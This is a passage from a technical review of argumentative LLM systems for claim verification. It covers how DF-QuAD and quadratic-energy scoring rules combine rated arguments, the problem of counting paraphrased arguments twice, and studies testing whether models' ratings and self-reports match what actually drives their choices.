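They don't explain this, but the number of arguments is a plausible reason. Three models with up to three arguments each can give a claim nine arguments in the first layer. Suppose that GPT-4o mini labels the claim "probably true", which gives it a starting score of 0.75, and labels all nine arguments "quite certain", or 0.65. Three arguments support the claim and six attack it. DF-QuAD combines the supporters to 0.957 and the attackers to 0.998. These are nearly equal, so the claim ends at 0.72 and is still rated true. Under quadratic energy, the attackers' total strength exceeds the supporters' by 1.95,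 which lowers the claim's score to 0.16. If the evaluator's initial rating of the claim is more reliable than the small models' arguments, DF-QuAD benefits because many arguments on both sides barely change that rating.

Han and colleagues (2026) also tested letting a language model weigh the arguments instead of the formula, using their six debate datasets. At depth 2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the same arguments, links, ratings and starting score as the formula and reached 75.1% accuracy, compared with the 78.4% already mentioned for the formula with weighted arrows. Counting the first-layer arguments on each side gave 71.8%. That count uses no starting score, so it is fairer to compare it with the formula's 74.7% from a neutral start. On these debates, the formula was about three points more accurate than either alternative, and it is also easier to check.

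### Counting the same argument twice

Both rules use only numbers, not the text of the arguments. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) formally represents the strengths on each side as an unordered collection in which the same value can appear several times. Both rules therefore treat two supporting arguments of strength 0.7 the same way whether they give different reasons or one reason in different words.

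Suppose a neutral claim has a supporter rated 0.7, that Kepler's works were once controversial, and an attacker rated 0.8. DF-QuAD gives 0.45, so the claim is false. Now a second model adds that Kepler's writings once caused controversy, and the evaluator rates that 0.7 as well. The two supporters combine to 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, and the claim becomes true at 0.555, though nobody has offered a new reason. Quadratic energy is even more sensitive to this:

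| Versions of the supporter | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.555 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 0.587 | 0.814 |

A weak argument can outweigh a strong one if it is repeated enough times. Under DF-QuAD, eight versions of a supporting argument rated 0.2 combine to 0.83, which outweighs an attacking argument rated 0.8. Under quadratic energy, five versions are enough.

The product in DF-QuAD would make sense if each strength were the chance that an argument is sound and those chances were independent. The combined strength would then be the chance that at least one argument on that side is sound. But two paraphrases of the same argument are almost completely dependent, since they are sound or unsound together. The same problem arises with arguments that look different but rest on one source, such as two newspaper reports based on the same press release.

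The original ArgLLMs avoid the simplest form of this problem because each statement gets only one supporter and one attacker. Repetition can still occur in the second layer. If the model supports "Kepler's works were once controversial" by rewording it, and rates both versions 0.7, the original statement's score rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91 again, unless an attacker in the second layer offsets the increase.

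Ng and colleagues tried to remove duplicate arguments. They used a small model to turn each argument into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then merged sufficiently similar pairs from different models' trees. Merging never improved accuracy in twelve comparisons across three datasets, two depths and two kinds of starting score, and it lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points on average.

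This result doesn't show that double counting is harmless. The method doesn't merge repeated arguments within one model's tree, and it may merge arguments that differ in a detail that matters. If three models trained by different companies give the same reason, that is weak evidence that the reason is a good one, and merging discards that evidence. A difference of less than one point in average accuracy is also compatible with serious errors on the claims where duplicates decide the verdict.

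Freedman and colleagues' 2026 work on trained rating models allows any number of arguments on each side, so the formula can again weigh duplicates against real reasons. An optional penalty for rating paraphrases differently makes the ratings more consistent, but the formula still counts each paraphrase separately, so two paraphrases rated 0.7 combine to 0.91.

### What the formal principles justify

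Researchers in formal argumentation defend rules like these by showing that they satisfy general principles. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) lists three that both DF-QuAD and quadratic energy satisfy: monotonicity and balance, which came up earlier, and duality. Duality means that a supporter pushes a score towards 1 as hard as an equally strong attacker pushes it towards 0. Freedman and colleagues prove the version of monotonicity that their guarantee of contestability requires.

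Only quadratic energy satisfies *strict* monotonicity, under which a stronger supporter must raise the result. DF-QuAD fails because the total strength of each side cannot exceed 1. Once one attacker has a strength of 1, further attackers change nothing. The supporters can at most match the attackers' total, so they can never lift the claim above its starting score. *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) identifies this saturation as the main reason why DF-QuAD and its predecessor lack some of the guarantees that other rules have.

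In *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) show that DF-QuAD can give strange results. A claim that starts at 1 and has one attacker of strength 1 falls to 0, as it would from any other starting score. If another attacker and a supporter are added, both of strength 1, the claim returns to 1, even though it still has more attackers than supporters. The one supporter moves the claim from complete rejection to complete acceptance. This is not the kind of sudden jump that Rago and colleagues designed DF-QuAD to remove, because a weaker supporter would have had a smaller effect.

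Complete saturation can occur in an ArgLLM because the usual rating prompt allows ratings of 100%. The seven labels that Ng and colleagues use prevent this because the highest is 0.95, but two arguments with that label still combine to 0.9975.

Alfano and colleagues check each rule against twelve principles. DF-QuAD satisfies seven and quadratic energy satisfies all twelve. They mark DF-QuAD as failing monotony, whereas *Argumentation for Common Ground* counts it as monotonic. This is probably because Alfano and colleagues require a stronger supporting argument to raise the result, while the other paper only requires that it not lower the result.

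Alfano and colleagues also object to quadratic energy because of a behavior that the twelve principles, all of which it satisfies, don't rule out. Suppose a claim starts at 1 and every argument has strength 1. Quadratic energy gives the claim 0.2 whether it has two attackers and no supporters or 102 attackers and 100 supporters. The second debate is almost evenly split, but the rule uses only the difference between the attackers' total strength and the supporters'.

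To fix this, they scale the energy by how one-sided the debate is. One version multiplies E by its absolute value and divides it by the total strength of all the arguments on both sides, before the rule squares it as usual. With seven attackers and five supporters, the claim in their example then ends at 0.9. A second new rule, called drl, adds a setting for how much weight the arguments get relative to the starting score. In an ArgLLM, someone would then have to choose that weight explicitly instead of leaving it implicit in the formula.

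The scaled version of the new rules barely moves a claim's score when support and attack are nearly equal. In the Kepler example at depth 1, it moves a neutral claim only to 0.5001. It also counts a paraphrase as a new argument. With a supporter rated 0.7 and an attacker rated 0.8, the claim scores just below 0.5, but adding a paraphrase of the supporter raises it to 0.513 and reverses the verdict. *Gradual semantics accounting for similarity between arguments* (Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues, 2018) proposes rules for this problem, but such rules need a measure of similarity as an extra input.

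### Conventions that the principles leave open

One of the twelve principles, called independence, is that an argument's strength shouldn't depend on arguments that have no connection to it in the graph. None of the twelve, including this one, requires two supporters to rest on separate evidence. Treating every supporter as a new reason assumes that they do, and someone can check that only by reading the arguments.

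Duality is wrong for some claims, although it has a formal defence and is a sensible default when nobody knows more about the claim. Take the claim that Spain banned all of Kepler's books. One book that was freely on sale refutes it, but even many banned books don't prove it. Suppose an attacking argument with that counterexample scores 0.95, and ten supporting arguments, each naming a banned book, score 0.6 apiece. DF-QuAD combines the supporting scores to 0.9999 and gives the claim a final score of about 0.525, so it counts as true. The formula cannot represent the fact that the claim's logical form makes the counterexample decisive.

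The cut-off between true and false is also a convention. Freedman and colleagues chose 0.5 in 2024 because it suited the task, and did not tune it. They count a score of exactly 0.5 as false, while Ng and colleagues and Han and colleagues count it as true. Exact ties are easy to produce when a claim starts from a neutral score. One occurs if an argument for the claim and an argument against it get the same label from a list of seven. Another occurs if the model returns "N/A" for both sides, in which case a claim with no arguments at all would be false in one system and true in another.

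The 2026 system with trained ratings uses two cut-offs instead of one. It labels a claim "False" if the score is at or below the lower cut-off, "True" if it is at or above the upper one, and "Uncertain" if it is in between. If the cut-offs were 0.4 and 0.6, the Kepler claim would be "Uncertain" at both depths, with scores of 0.575 and 0.46, and the second layer would no longer reverse the verdict. A claim whose score moved from 0.59 to 0.61 would still change label, but only from "Uncertain" to "True", not from "False" to "True".

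## Three views of what the score shows

Anyone who applies DF-QuAD to the two rated arguments about Kepler, with a neutral starting score, gets 0.575. People disagree about what that number shows. One view is that the score comes with a faithful explanation. A second view objects that the guarantee of faithfulness covers only the formula, since an opaque language model supplies everything the formula works on. A third treats the tree of arguments as an aid to making decisions and judges it by how useful it is. The computer scientist Francesca Toni has co-written papers that defend the first view and a paper that suggests the third, so the views don't belong to rival groups.

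### The case for a faithful explanation

Freedman and colleagues start from the problem that a written chain of thought need not determine the answer that follows. In their chain-of-thought baseline, they pass the written reasoning back to the model in a separate request and ask for a verdict. The request includes every step, but nobody can see how much each one affects the verdict.

In an ArgLLM, the formula performs this last step using only the ratings, the claim's starting score and the links between arguments. The tree is therefore a complete record of what went into the result, which is why Freedman and colleagues apply Rudin's phrase about interpretable models to these trees. They also compare an ArgLLM to a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of simple questions. A lender's tree might check whether an applicant earns above a certain amount, and then whether the applicant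 has ever missed a payment. The tree reaches its decision by following the applicant's path through these questions, so a description of that path is necessarily faithful.

A reader can also work out what the result would have been with different ratings. With a neutral starting score, the Kepler claim counts as true because the model rated its supporting argument 0.85 and its attacking argument 0.70. If the model had rated the attacking argument 0.85 or higher, the claim would have counted as false. With a chain of thought, a reader would have to run the model again to find out what it would have answered without the third step.

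Ng and colleagues make the same case for several models working together, where free-form debate makes it even harder to trace a decision. In their example about Americans going to college, GPT-4o mini reasoned step by step that the US has a high share of young adults with degrees, that this doesn't show how many are enrolled, and that the claim therefore lacks a definitive basis. It wrongly answered "False". The tree of arguments from three smaller models, with GPT-4o mini as the evaluator, gave the claim a score of 0.837, and a reader can see which arguments produced that score. They also write that earlier work has shown ArgLLMs to be more faithful than a single model, but the case for faithfulness in that work was based on the method's design, and the experiments measured accuracy.

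Freedman and colleagues give the most careful wording in their 2026 paper on trained ratings, where they claim "procedural faithfulness by construction", meaning faithfulness to the arguments and scores that determine the verdict. In this form the claim is correct, but it requires very little of the ratings. One of the paper's baselines gives every argument a base score of 0.5, regardless of its content, and its explanations are exactly as faithful in this sense as those of the trained system.

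### The objection about opaque inputs

Many researchers call an explanation faithful only if it accurately represents how the model produced its output. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), for example, the question is how well an explanation reflects "a model's true reasoning process". The Kepler tree fails that standard, because it doesn't show why Mixtral rated the argument about controversy 0.85 rather than 0.4.

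Researchers who build these systems accept the premise of the objection. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* states that the opacity of language models makes it impossible to explain their outputs faithfully, but it also calls argument trees faithful by construction. Both statements can be true if the second is only about the formula. But a language model also produces each rating, so the first statement applies to every number in the tree.

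Freedman and colleagues (2024) raise a similar point against a method from Tafjord and colleagues (2022), who trained an extra model to check whether a chain of reasoning steps leads to the answer. Freedman and colleagues object that this method relies on an external opaque model, which can't provide any guarantees. An ArgLLM also relies on an opaque model, but at an earlier stage.

This criticism of ArgLLMs is an inference from such statements and from work on related systems. The closest parallel is in malware analysis. In *MARS*, Choi (2026) has a language model list suspicious or harmless features of a program, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5, and a fixed rule turns the list into a score. A sign that the program would keep running after a restart has a weight of 2.0, and severity 4 multiplies that by 1.25, so it adds 2.5 points. A trusted signature of severity 3 subtracts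 1.5. Anyone can check the sum, but Choi points out that this doesn't make the listed features correct or reveal the model's internal reasoning. The score is also reproducible only from the same list, and the model may produce a different one next time. These limits also apply to an ArgLLM's arguments and ratings.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on how language models explain themselves, gives two reasons for doubt that apply here. Models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs, and a faithful explanation requires separating the decision from the writing of the explanation. ArgLLMs partly meet this requirement, since the formula determines the final decision. But each rating is also a small decision, and it comes with no explanation. The rating prompt in Freedman and colleagues' 2026 system tells the model to reply with only the number.

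### How far the decision-tree comparison holds

The inputs to a decision tree are usually measurements or records. If a tree for choosing a treatment uses blood pressure, a nurse can take a reading and a second nurse can check it. The reading doesn't depend on which treatment the tree leads to.

By contrast, no instrument can confirm a rating of 0.85, and the model that gives it may already have an opinion about the claim, since the prompt includes the claim when the model rates a first-layer argument. Han and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues on what happens when outside evidence conflicts with a model's existing knowledge, and report that confirmation bias can influence the model's judgements. If ratings have the same bias, a model that believes a claim will rate the arguments for it too highly. Suppose one argument for a neutral claim and one against it each deserve 0.7,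 which would leave the claim at 0.5. A model that leans towards "true" might rate the supporting argument 0.8 and the opposing one 0.6, and the formula would return 0.6. The explanation would attribute the verdict to the supporting argument, although the model's prior opinion had decided it.

Decision trees often use judgements too, such as a patient's pain score or a teacher's grade for an essay, and they are still considered interpretable. A tree that uses a pain score explains the decision *given* that score, and we can ask the patient about the score. An ArgLLM likewise explains its verdict given the ratings. But if we ask the model why it chose 0.85, it produces another self-explanation, which is open to the same doubts as its other self-explanations.

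A decision tree's questions are also fixed in advance, whereas an ArgLLM generates new arguments for each claim. If Mixtral omits the fact that the Inquisition published its lists of banned books, the calculation will still look complete.

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* introduces ArgEval, a system that is much closer to a decision tree. ArgEval recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model uses clinical guidelines to build a general tree of arguments for each treatment in advance, and attaches a condition to each argument. For instance, one argument against surgery applies only if the tumour involves a critical brain area or the patient scores below 50 on a 100-point scale of everyday functioning. The model then extracts details such as age and tumour location from each patient's description, and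 the system drops every argument whose condition isn't met.

A language model still gives the ratings, but it does so before seeing any patient, so it can't adjust them to suit a verdict on a particular person. This removes one source of bias, but the model still affects the inputs because the calculation depends on how it interprets the patient's description. When the description placed the tumour in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, the model failed to work out that the conditions against surgery applied, and the system ranked surgery too high.

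### An unexplained verdict at the root

The objection is strongest when the model also estimates the claim's starting score. Suppose it puts a claim at 0.8, then rates the supporting argument 0.5 and the attacking argument 0.8. DF-QuAD gives

0.8 − 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.56

and the claim counts as true. Anyone who reads the two arguments will see that the case against is stronger. The only thing in favour of the verdict is the initial 0.8, which has no reasons attached. From a neutral start, the same two arguments would give 0.35, which is false.

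The original Kepler example has this problem in a milder form. The claim's implied starting score was about 0.71, so it would have counted as true without any arguments, yet Mixtral's direct answer was "False". The same model seems to have rejected the claim under one prompt and given it about a 71% chance under another. The difference may come from the wording of the prompts or from chance, and we can't tell which from the tree.

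A neutral start avoids the problem, and Ng and colleagues present it as a way to combine several models' perspectives without biasing the outcome. A model's prior opinion can still affect the score through the ratings, but no longer as a single unsupported number.

The drawback is that the unexplained number is often informative. In Freedman and colleagues' 2024 tests and in Han and colleagues' debates, accuracy was several points higher with an estimated start. But in ArgEval's evaluation, the estimated start did worse in all eight matched comparisons. With Qwen3-30B and the simplest trees, the share of recommendations in the right range fell from 88% to 74%. This is probably because the model scores each treatment before it has any information about the patient, and a treatment that is good in general can be wrong for a particular person. In claim verification, the model scores the actual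 claim. An estimated start seems to help when the model has the details of the case, which is also when the estimate amounts to a direct verdict on the case.

### The tree as a scaffold

One can accept the whole objection and still think the method is worthwhile. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni tested a simplified relative of an ArgLLM, in which the model rated four attributes of two options and wrote no arguments. The ratings only partly identified what appeared to drive the model's choice, though they were more reproducible than the model's direct reports. Freedman and Toni don't regard this as a failure of argumentation, because they see its purpose as making decisions easier to explain and contest. They suggest that the ratings may be more useful as "a stable and contestable scaffold for decision-making" than as a readout of the model's hidden priorities.

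A scaffold should be judged by whether people can work with it and whether it leads to good decisions. It doesn't have to reproduce what happened inside the model, just as a checklist for buying a house can be useful without describing how anyone's brain weighs up houses.

*ArgLLM-App* lets users inspect and change the arguments behind a score. Its main example is the claim that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030, which nobody can yet label true or false. The user sees the arguments on each side and can move a slider to change a rating, or add an argument that the model missed. The app then recalculates the score. It allows at most two layers of arguments to avoid overloading users, but that may still be too many. With the maximum of four supporters and four attackers for every statement, two layers produce a tree of 73 nodes, and few people would read all of them, as a faithful explanation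 would require.

Han and colleagues judge such systems by how well they predict. They treat the design of the arguments, the source of the ratings and the role of the formula as choices to make for each task, and conclude that no method is best on every task. They don't ask whether the score reveals the model's reasoning.

A fixed scoring rule used as a scaffold can produce worse verdicts than asking the model directly. Choi gave six language models the same evidence about 1,195 programs and compared the rule-based score with each model's direct verdict. The direct verdict was more accurate for every model, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. It was also more consistent across repeated runs, in contrast to Freedman and Toni's finding about ratings. The scoring rule did let Choi recompute old verdicts exactly and apply a revised rule to the saved lists without calling the model again, even for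 two models that their provider had since withdrawn. Choi concludes that the direct method is better when someone needs only a verdict. The rule was a weighted sum with no arguments attacking one another, so the size of the loss may not carry over to ArgLLMs, but the trade-off probably does.

Good prediction and easy inspection can also conflict within an ArgLLM. When Freedman and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B model to give ratings that lead to correct verdicts, the best version raised accuracy on 750 claims from 58.5% to 67.7%. They also tested whether the ratings ranked arguments correctly by quality, using sets of arguments that GPT-5 had written from strongest to weakest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had ranked in the same order. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the untrained model scored 0.88 and the more accurate one 0.71. Extra training on ranking and consistency raised the ranking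 score to 0.92, but accuracy fell back to 58.4%.

A user who inspects the more accurate system's ratings will therefore more often find a weak argument rated above a strong one, and correcting the order might make the verdict worse. Accuracy and well-ordered ratings don't always conflict, though. On a second set of 1,746 real-world claims, the version with extra training was at least as accurate as the one without it.

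### What would count for or against each view

The dispute is partly about whether "the system" that needs explaining includes the language model. No experiment can settle this. Only a tree whose published ratings don't produce its published score could refute the narrow claim.

Most readers of an explanation have a broader question, whether the claim came out true *because of* these arguments. A researcher could test this by giving the evaluator strong arguments, written by someone else, for a claim that the model rejects when asked directly. If the score rises above 0.5, the arguments influence the verdict. If the ratings keep favouring the model's original answer whatever the arguments are, the tree has little effect. With an estimated start, a simpler check is to delete all the arguments and count how many verdicts stay the same.

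If the objection about opaque inputs is right, things missing from the tree will change the ratings. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) provides a way to test this, by measuring which concepts in a question most affect a model's answer and then checking whether the model's explanation mentions them. For an ArgLLM, one could run the made-up case of the well-known historian as a real experiment, keeping the arguments the same and checking whether the ratings change. A large change would support the objection, which would be weaker if the ratings responded only to the content of the arguments.

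Such a test needs a control because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* warns, a language model can give different outputs for an identical prompt, and changes in spacing or capitalization can also affect its output. A rating that moves from 0.7 to 0.8 after the historian appears is evidence only if rerunning the original prompt doesn't move it as much.

The decisive test of the scaffold view would be whether people who can inspect and edit a tree catch more mistakes, or make better decisions, than people who get a direct answer from the same model. The view would lose support if they do no better, or if the direct answer is so much more accurate that their corrections can't make up the difference. The main papers don't report such a comparison. Freedman and colleagues planned human evaluations in 2024, and in 2026 the paper on trained ratings and the paper on ArgEval both still listed user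 studies as future work.

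## Whether the ratings match what drives the model's choices

To test whether a model's ratings reflect what drives its choices, a researcher has to find out what drives them without asking the model. Freedman and Toni infer these drivers from a long series of choices, much as a shop might learn from a customer's purchases that the customer cares more about price than brand. They then compare the result with the model's reports. Their study doesn't include a full ArgLLM, but one of the two kinds of report they examine works much like one.

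### Inferring what mattered from choices

In each problem, the model chooses between two options that have four attributes, each at a low, medium or high level. The problems cover drugs, public policy and software. For drugs, the attributes are efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option beats the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involves a trade-off. The objectives, such as improving patients' outcomes over five years, are vague so that they don't imply a correct answer.

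Each theme has 400 problems for working out what drives the choices and 100 for testing the result. Each problem has four versions, which vary the order of the attributes and swap the labels A and B, and the model answers each version three times. Freedman and Toni ran GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in a "thinking" and a "non-thinking" setting. These are small models by the standards of late 2026.

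For each theme and setting, they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability p that the model will choose option A:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here d₁ is the number of levels by which A beats B on the first attribute, from −2 to 2, and the weight β₁ measures how much each level affects the model's choices. β₀ captures any general preference for whichever option is labeled A. An attribute's contribution is its weight times its difference. The inferred driver of a choice is the attribute that contributes most toward the option the regression predicts.

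Freedman and Toni compare this driver with two reports. In the direct report, the model chooses an option and names the attribute that mattered most, all in one line. The other report, which they call a score-based judge, resembles an ArgLLM. They start a fresh conversation and ask the same model to rate how decisive each attribute difference is, from 0 to 1, without asking for a choice. They give a rating a plus sign if the attribute favours A and a minus sign if it favours B, then add the four signed ratings. A positive total counts as a choice of A.

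### One decision, three reasons

The numbers below are made up, but the weights follow the order that Freedman and Toni found for GPT-5-mini without thinking: efficacy, safety, durability, adherence. The general preference β₀ is zero.

| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Weight | Contribution | Judge's rating, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | High | Medium | +1 | 1.2 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
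| Safety | Low | Medium | −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Durability | High | Low | +2 | 0.8 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Adherence | Medium | High | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | | | +1.4 | +0.3 |

The regression's total of 1.4 corresponds to an 80% chance of choosing drug A. The inferred driver is durability because, although efficacy has a larger weight, the drugs differ by two levels on durability and only one on efficacy. Suppose the model chooses A and names efficacy as the most important attribute. The judge's total also favours A, but it rates safety highest, which is a reason to choose B. All three methods then favour A, but each gives a different attribute as the most important.

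Freedman and Toni take the highest rating on either side, so the judge's top attribute can be a reason against the winning option, but the regression's driver always favours the option it predicts. The two therefore disagree whenever the judge rates an argument for the losing side highest, even if that rating is fair.

The judge uses a plain sum instead of DF-QuAD, but both methods favour drug A here. For the claim that drug A is better, DF-QuAD combines the two supporting ratings into 0.88 and the two attacking ratings into 0.84. If the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, it ends at 0.52.

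### How often the reports match

On the test problems, the regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. Weighting every attribute equally predicted 69.2%, and counting the attributes on each side predicted 63.4%. The choices are therefore far from random, and the models weight some attributes more than others. The judge's choice matched the regression's prediction 76.7% of the time.

The attributes matched less often. The attribute the model named was the inferred driver in 61.0% of cases, and the judge's top attribute was in 61.3%, so rating each attribute separately was no better overall than asking the model directly. The judge did better on drugs (63.3% against 57.4%) and slightly worse on policy and software.

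A model that always names its most heavily weighted attribute is a fairer baseline than random guessing among four attributes, which would match 25% of the time. If efficacy drove half of a model's choices, answering "efficacy" every time would match 50% of the time.

Freedman and Toni's definition of the driver probably makes the mismatch look larger than it is. When the regression predicts the wrong option, which happens about 20% of the time, its driver favours the option the model rejected. A stated reason that supports the model's actual choice can't match that driver. If stated reasons always support the actual choice, the match rate is about 76% when the regression predicts correctly (61.0 divided by 80.4).

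Many of the remaining mismatches occur when the top two attributes contributed almost equally. Freedman and Toni sorted the cases by the gap between the two largest contributions, this time taking the driver from the option that the model chose. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps, the named attribute differed from the driver 42.0% of the time and the judge's top attribute differed 55.3% of the time. In the quarter with the largest gaps, these figures fell to 11.0% and 18.8%. Naming efficacy when durability mattered very slightly more is a small error, but the mismatches in the large-gap quarter are more serious because one attribute clearly mattered most.

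The models almost never gave an irrelevant attribute as their reason. In two control versions of the drugs theme, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with packaging symmetry or the thickness of the label's border. The models named these attributes in 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, the judge rated them highest in 1.1% to 1.3%, and the regression identified them as the driver in 1.1% to 1.6%.

Thinking generally helped the direct report. For the two GPT-5 models and Qwen, it raised the match rate in all nine combinations of model and theme, from an average of about 59% to 70%. For Ministral, it lowered the rate in all three themes. Ministral's thinking setting is a separately trained version of the model, and the regression also predicted its choices poorly, at about 65%, so the inferred drivers are less reliable. Match rates ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano without thinking on software to 85.2%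 for GPT-5-mini with thinking on policy, so the 61% average is a poor guide to any particular model.

### Repeatable ratings that miss the driver

Each test problem had twelve answers, from three runs on each of four versions. Pairs of the judge's choices on the same problem agreed 83.8% of the time, compared with 73.3% for direct choices. The judge's top attributes were also somewhat more consistent than the attributes that models named (68.7% compared with 62.4%).

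But when Freedman and Toni took the most common choice out of the twelve, the direct choice matched the regression on 87.0% of problems and the judge's choice on only 73.8%. Some advantage for direct choices is to be expected, because the regression learned from them. For attributes the two methods were nearly equal, at 57.2% for direct reports and 56.4% for the judge, so the judge's greater consistency didn't bring it closer to the inferred driver. A judge that rated safety highest in every problem would be perfectly consistent and would often be wrong. (How repeatable full ArgLLMs are is a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

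### Removing an attribute to see if the choice changes

The regression only finds patterns in past choices, so Freedman and Toni also changed the problems. They either removed an attribute from the description or set it to medium for both options. For GPT-5-mini on the drugs theme, altering the attributes with larger weights changed more choices. The pattern was similar for Ministral on software and for Qwen on policy, where setting effectiveness to medium changed 46.0% of choices. All three models ran without thinking.

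The most informative cases are the 314 in which the model named one attribute and the regression inferred another:

| Change to the problem | Choice changed after altering the inferred driver | Choice changed after altering the named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the attribute | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Setting it to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

The worked example shows why the two can differ. Without durability, the total falls from 1.4 to −0.2, so the regression predicts a switch to drug B. Without efficacy, which the model named, the total falls only to 0.2, so the regression still predicts drug A.

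Even with no attribute removed, two direct choices on the same problem differed about 27% of the time across the study. The 30.6% for named attributes may therefore not be far above noise, though the comparison is rough because choices in the three settings tested here may be steadier than the study average. Noise affects both columns, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. When the regression and the model disagree about what mattered, the regression is more often right.

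The inferred driver of the model's choices can still be wrong. Freedman and Toni tried two other ways to infer it. The first lets a difference of two levels count for more or less than twice as much as a difference of one. The second estimates a separate probability for every combination of differences, so attributes can interact. On the three main themes, these methods gave the same driver as the original regression in 95.8% and 92.9% of cases, respectively, and the main results barely changed.

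All three methods, however, use only the differences between the options. Suppose a model rejects any drug with low safety but otherwise ignores safety. Only the step from low to medium safety then affects its choices, but the methods can't distinguish it from the step from medium to high, because each is a difference of one level. The model could therefore name safety correctly and still be marked wrong.

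### From rated attributes to rated arguments

Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have a weak, "superficial" form of belief. They take the term from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that believing something means showing stable patterns in outward behaviour. The models act as if they had priorities among the attributes, but can only partly report those priorities.

This may not fully apply to ArgLLMs, because the researchers supply the attributes and determine which side each one favours, whereas an ArgLLM has to come up with the considerations itself. The tasks are also artificial. A second kind of problem, in which the model chooses a cybersecurity plan for a hospital based on six attributes, gave similar results. The named attribute matched the driver in 64.4% of cases for GPT-5-mini and 56.0% for Qwen, and the judge's top attribute matched it in 60.0% and 43.3%, respectively.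 However, this problem has the same basic format as the first.

Freedman and Toni's models choose in one conversation and rate in another, so their ratings can fail to match their choices. This mismatch can't occur in an ArgLLM, because the ratings determine the verdict. But the study gives reason to doubt that the highest-rated argument is the one that would have driven the model's decision if it had decided directly.

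One result about the ratings probably does carry over. When both options have the same level of an attribute, that attribute can't decide between them and should be rated 0. With thinking, the two GPT-5 models and Qwen almost always rated it 0. But in three other settings, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen without thinking, the model gave such attributes a positive rating more than 87% of the time. These ratings averaged about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for attributes that did differ. The models seem to have mixed how important an attribute is in general with how much it mattered in that choice.

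This didn't affect Freedman and Toni's results, because their formula ignores tied attributes. An ArgLLM doesn't filter out arguments that are irrelevant to the claim. If the model rates one 0.3 because its topic is important, its formula counts the full 0.3.

### Preferences that researchers put there

A model that names efficacy as a drug's most important attribute might be reporting what drove its own choice, or it might just know that people usually care about efficacy. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each of 100 imaginary agents, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each agent had randomly chosen weights for five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models never saw these weights.

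Plunkett and colleagues then asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute, and compared the answers with weights inferred from new choices. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For versions without this training, whose answers could only be guesses, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models' answers therefore contained some information about their preferences, but Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether it came from introspection. Learning to make the choices may also have taught the models to describe themselves in a matching way.

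A second round of training on accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled. For new agents, whose tastes the models had to imagine, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

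These results suggest that poor self-reports are partly due to how models are trained. Researchers could likewise train an ArgLLM's evaluator model on accurate reports instead of correct verdicts, though this might make its verdicts less accurate.

More reasoning is a less certain remedy. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that when a model explains its own answers, the explanations help a second model predict the first one's behavior. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations became only slightly more useful for this as it reasoned for longer, and for GPT-5.2 usefulness was unrelated to the length of reasoning. The clear benefit of thinking in Freedman and Toni's study may be limited to small models or simple choices.

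### Do models weigh a debate the way the formula does?

Another approach is to ask a model to rank the arguments in a debate and compare its ranking with one computed by a gradual semantics. If the rankings matched, the semantics would at least be a fair summary of how the model weighs arguments. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B on 19 online debates and the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*. They gave the models the arguments as a numbered list, without saying which supported or attacked which. They computed the comparison ranking with a semantics called QuAD, using the full graph of supports and attacks and a base score of 0.5 for every argument.

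With a plain prompt, the models' rankings of the online debates scored an average of 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Adding three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised the average to 0.46. For the play, the same change raised it from 0.11 to 0.35.

The models also relied on the order in which people had spoken, whereas QuAD gives the same result in any order. When Sanayei and colleagues rearranged the online debates without changing the graph, Llama 3 70B's score under the best prompt fell from 0.45 to 0.34. On the play, it fell from 0.35 to 0.17. Larger Llama models did better, but DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did worse on the online debates than all four general-purpose models.

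A model can judge arguments well and still score low here, because with every base score at 0.5, QuAD ranks arguments only by which other arguments support and attack them. A model that ranks an unopposed argument last because it is false loses points. QuAD also has the sudden jumps that DF-QuAD was designed to remove. Still, the experiment shows that these models, on their own, don't weigh a debate as the formula does, so the formula's steps shouldn't be read as a description of how the models weigh one.

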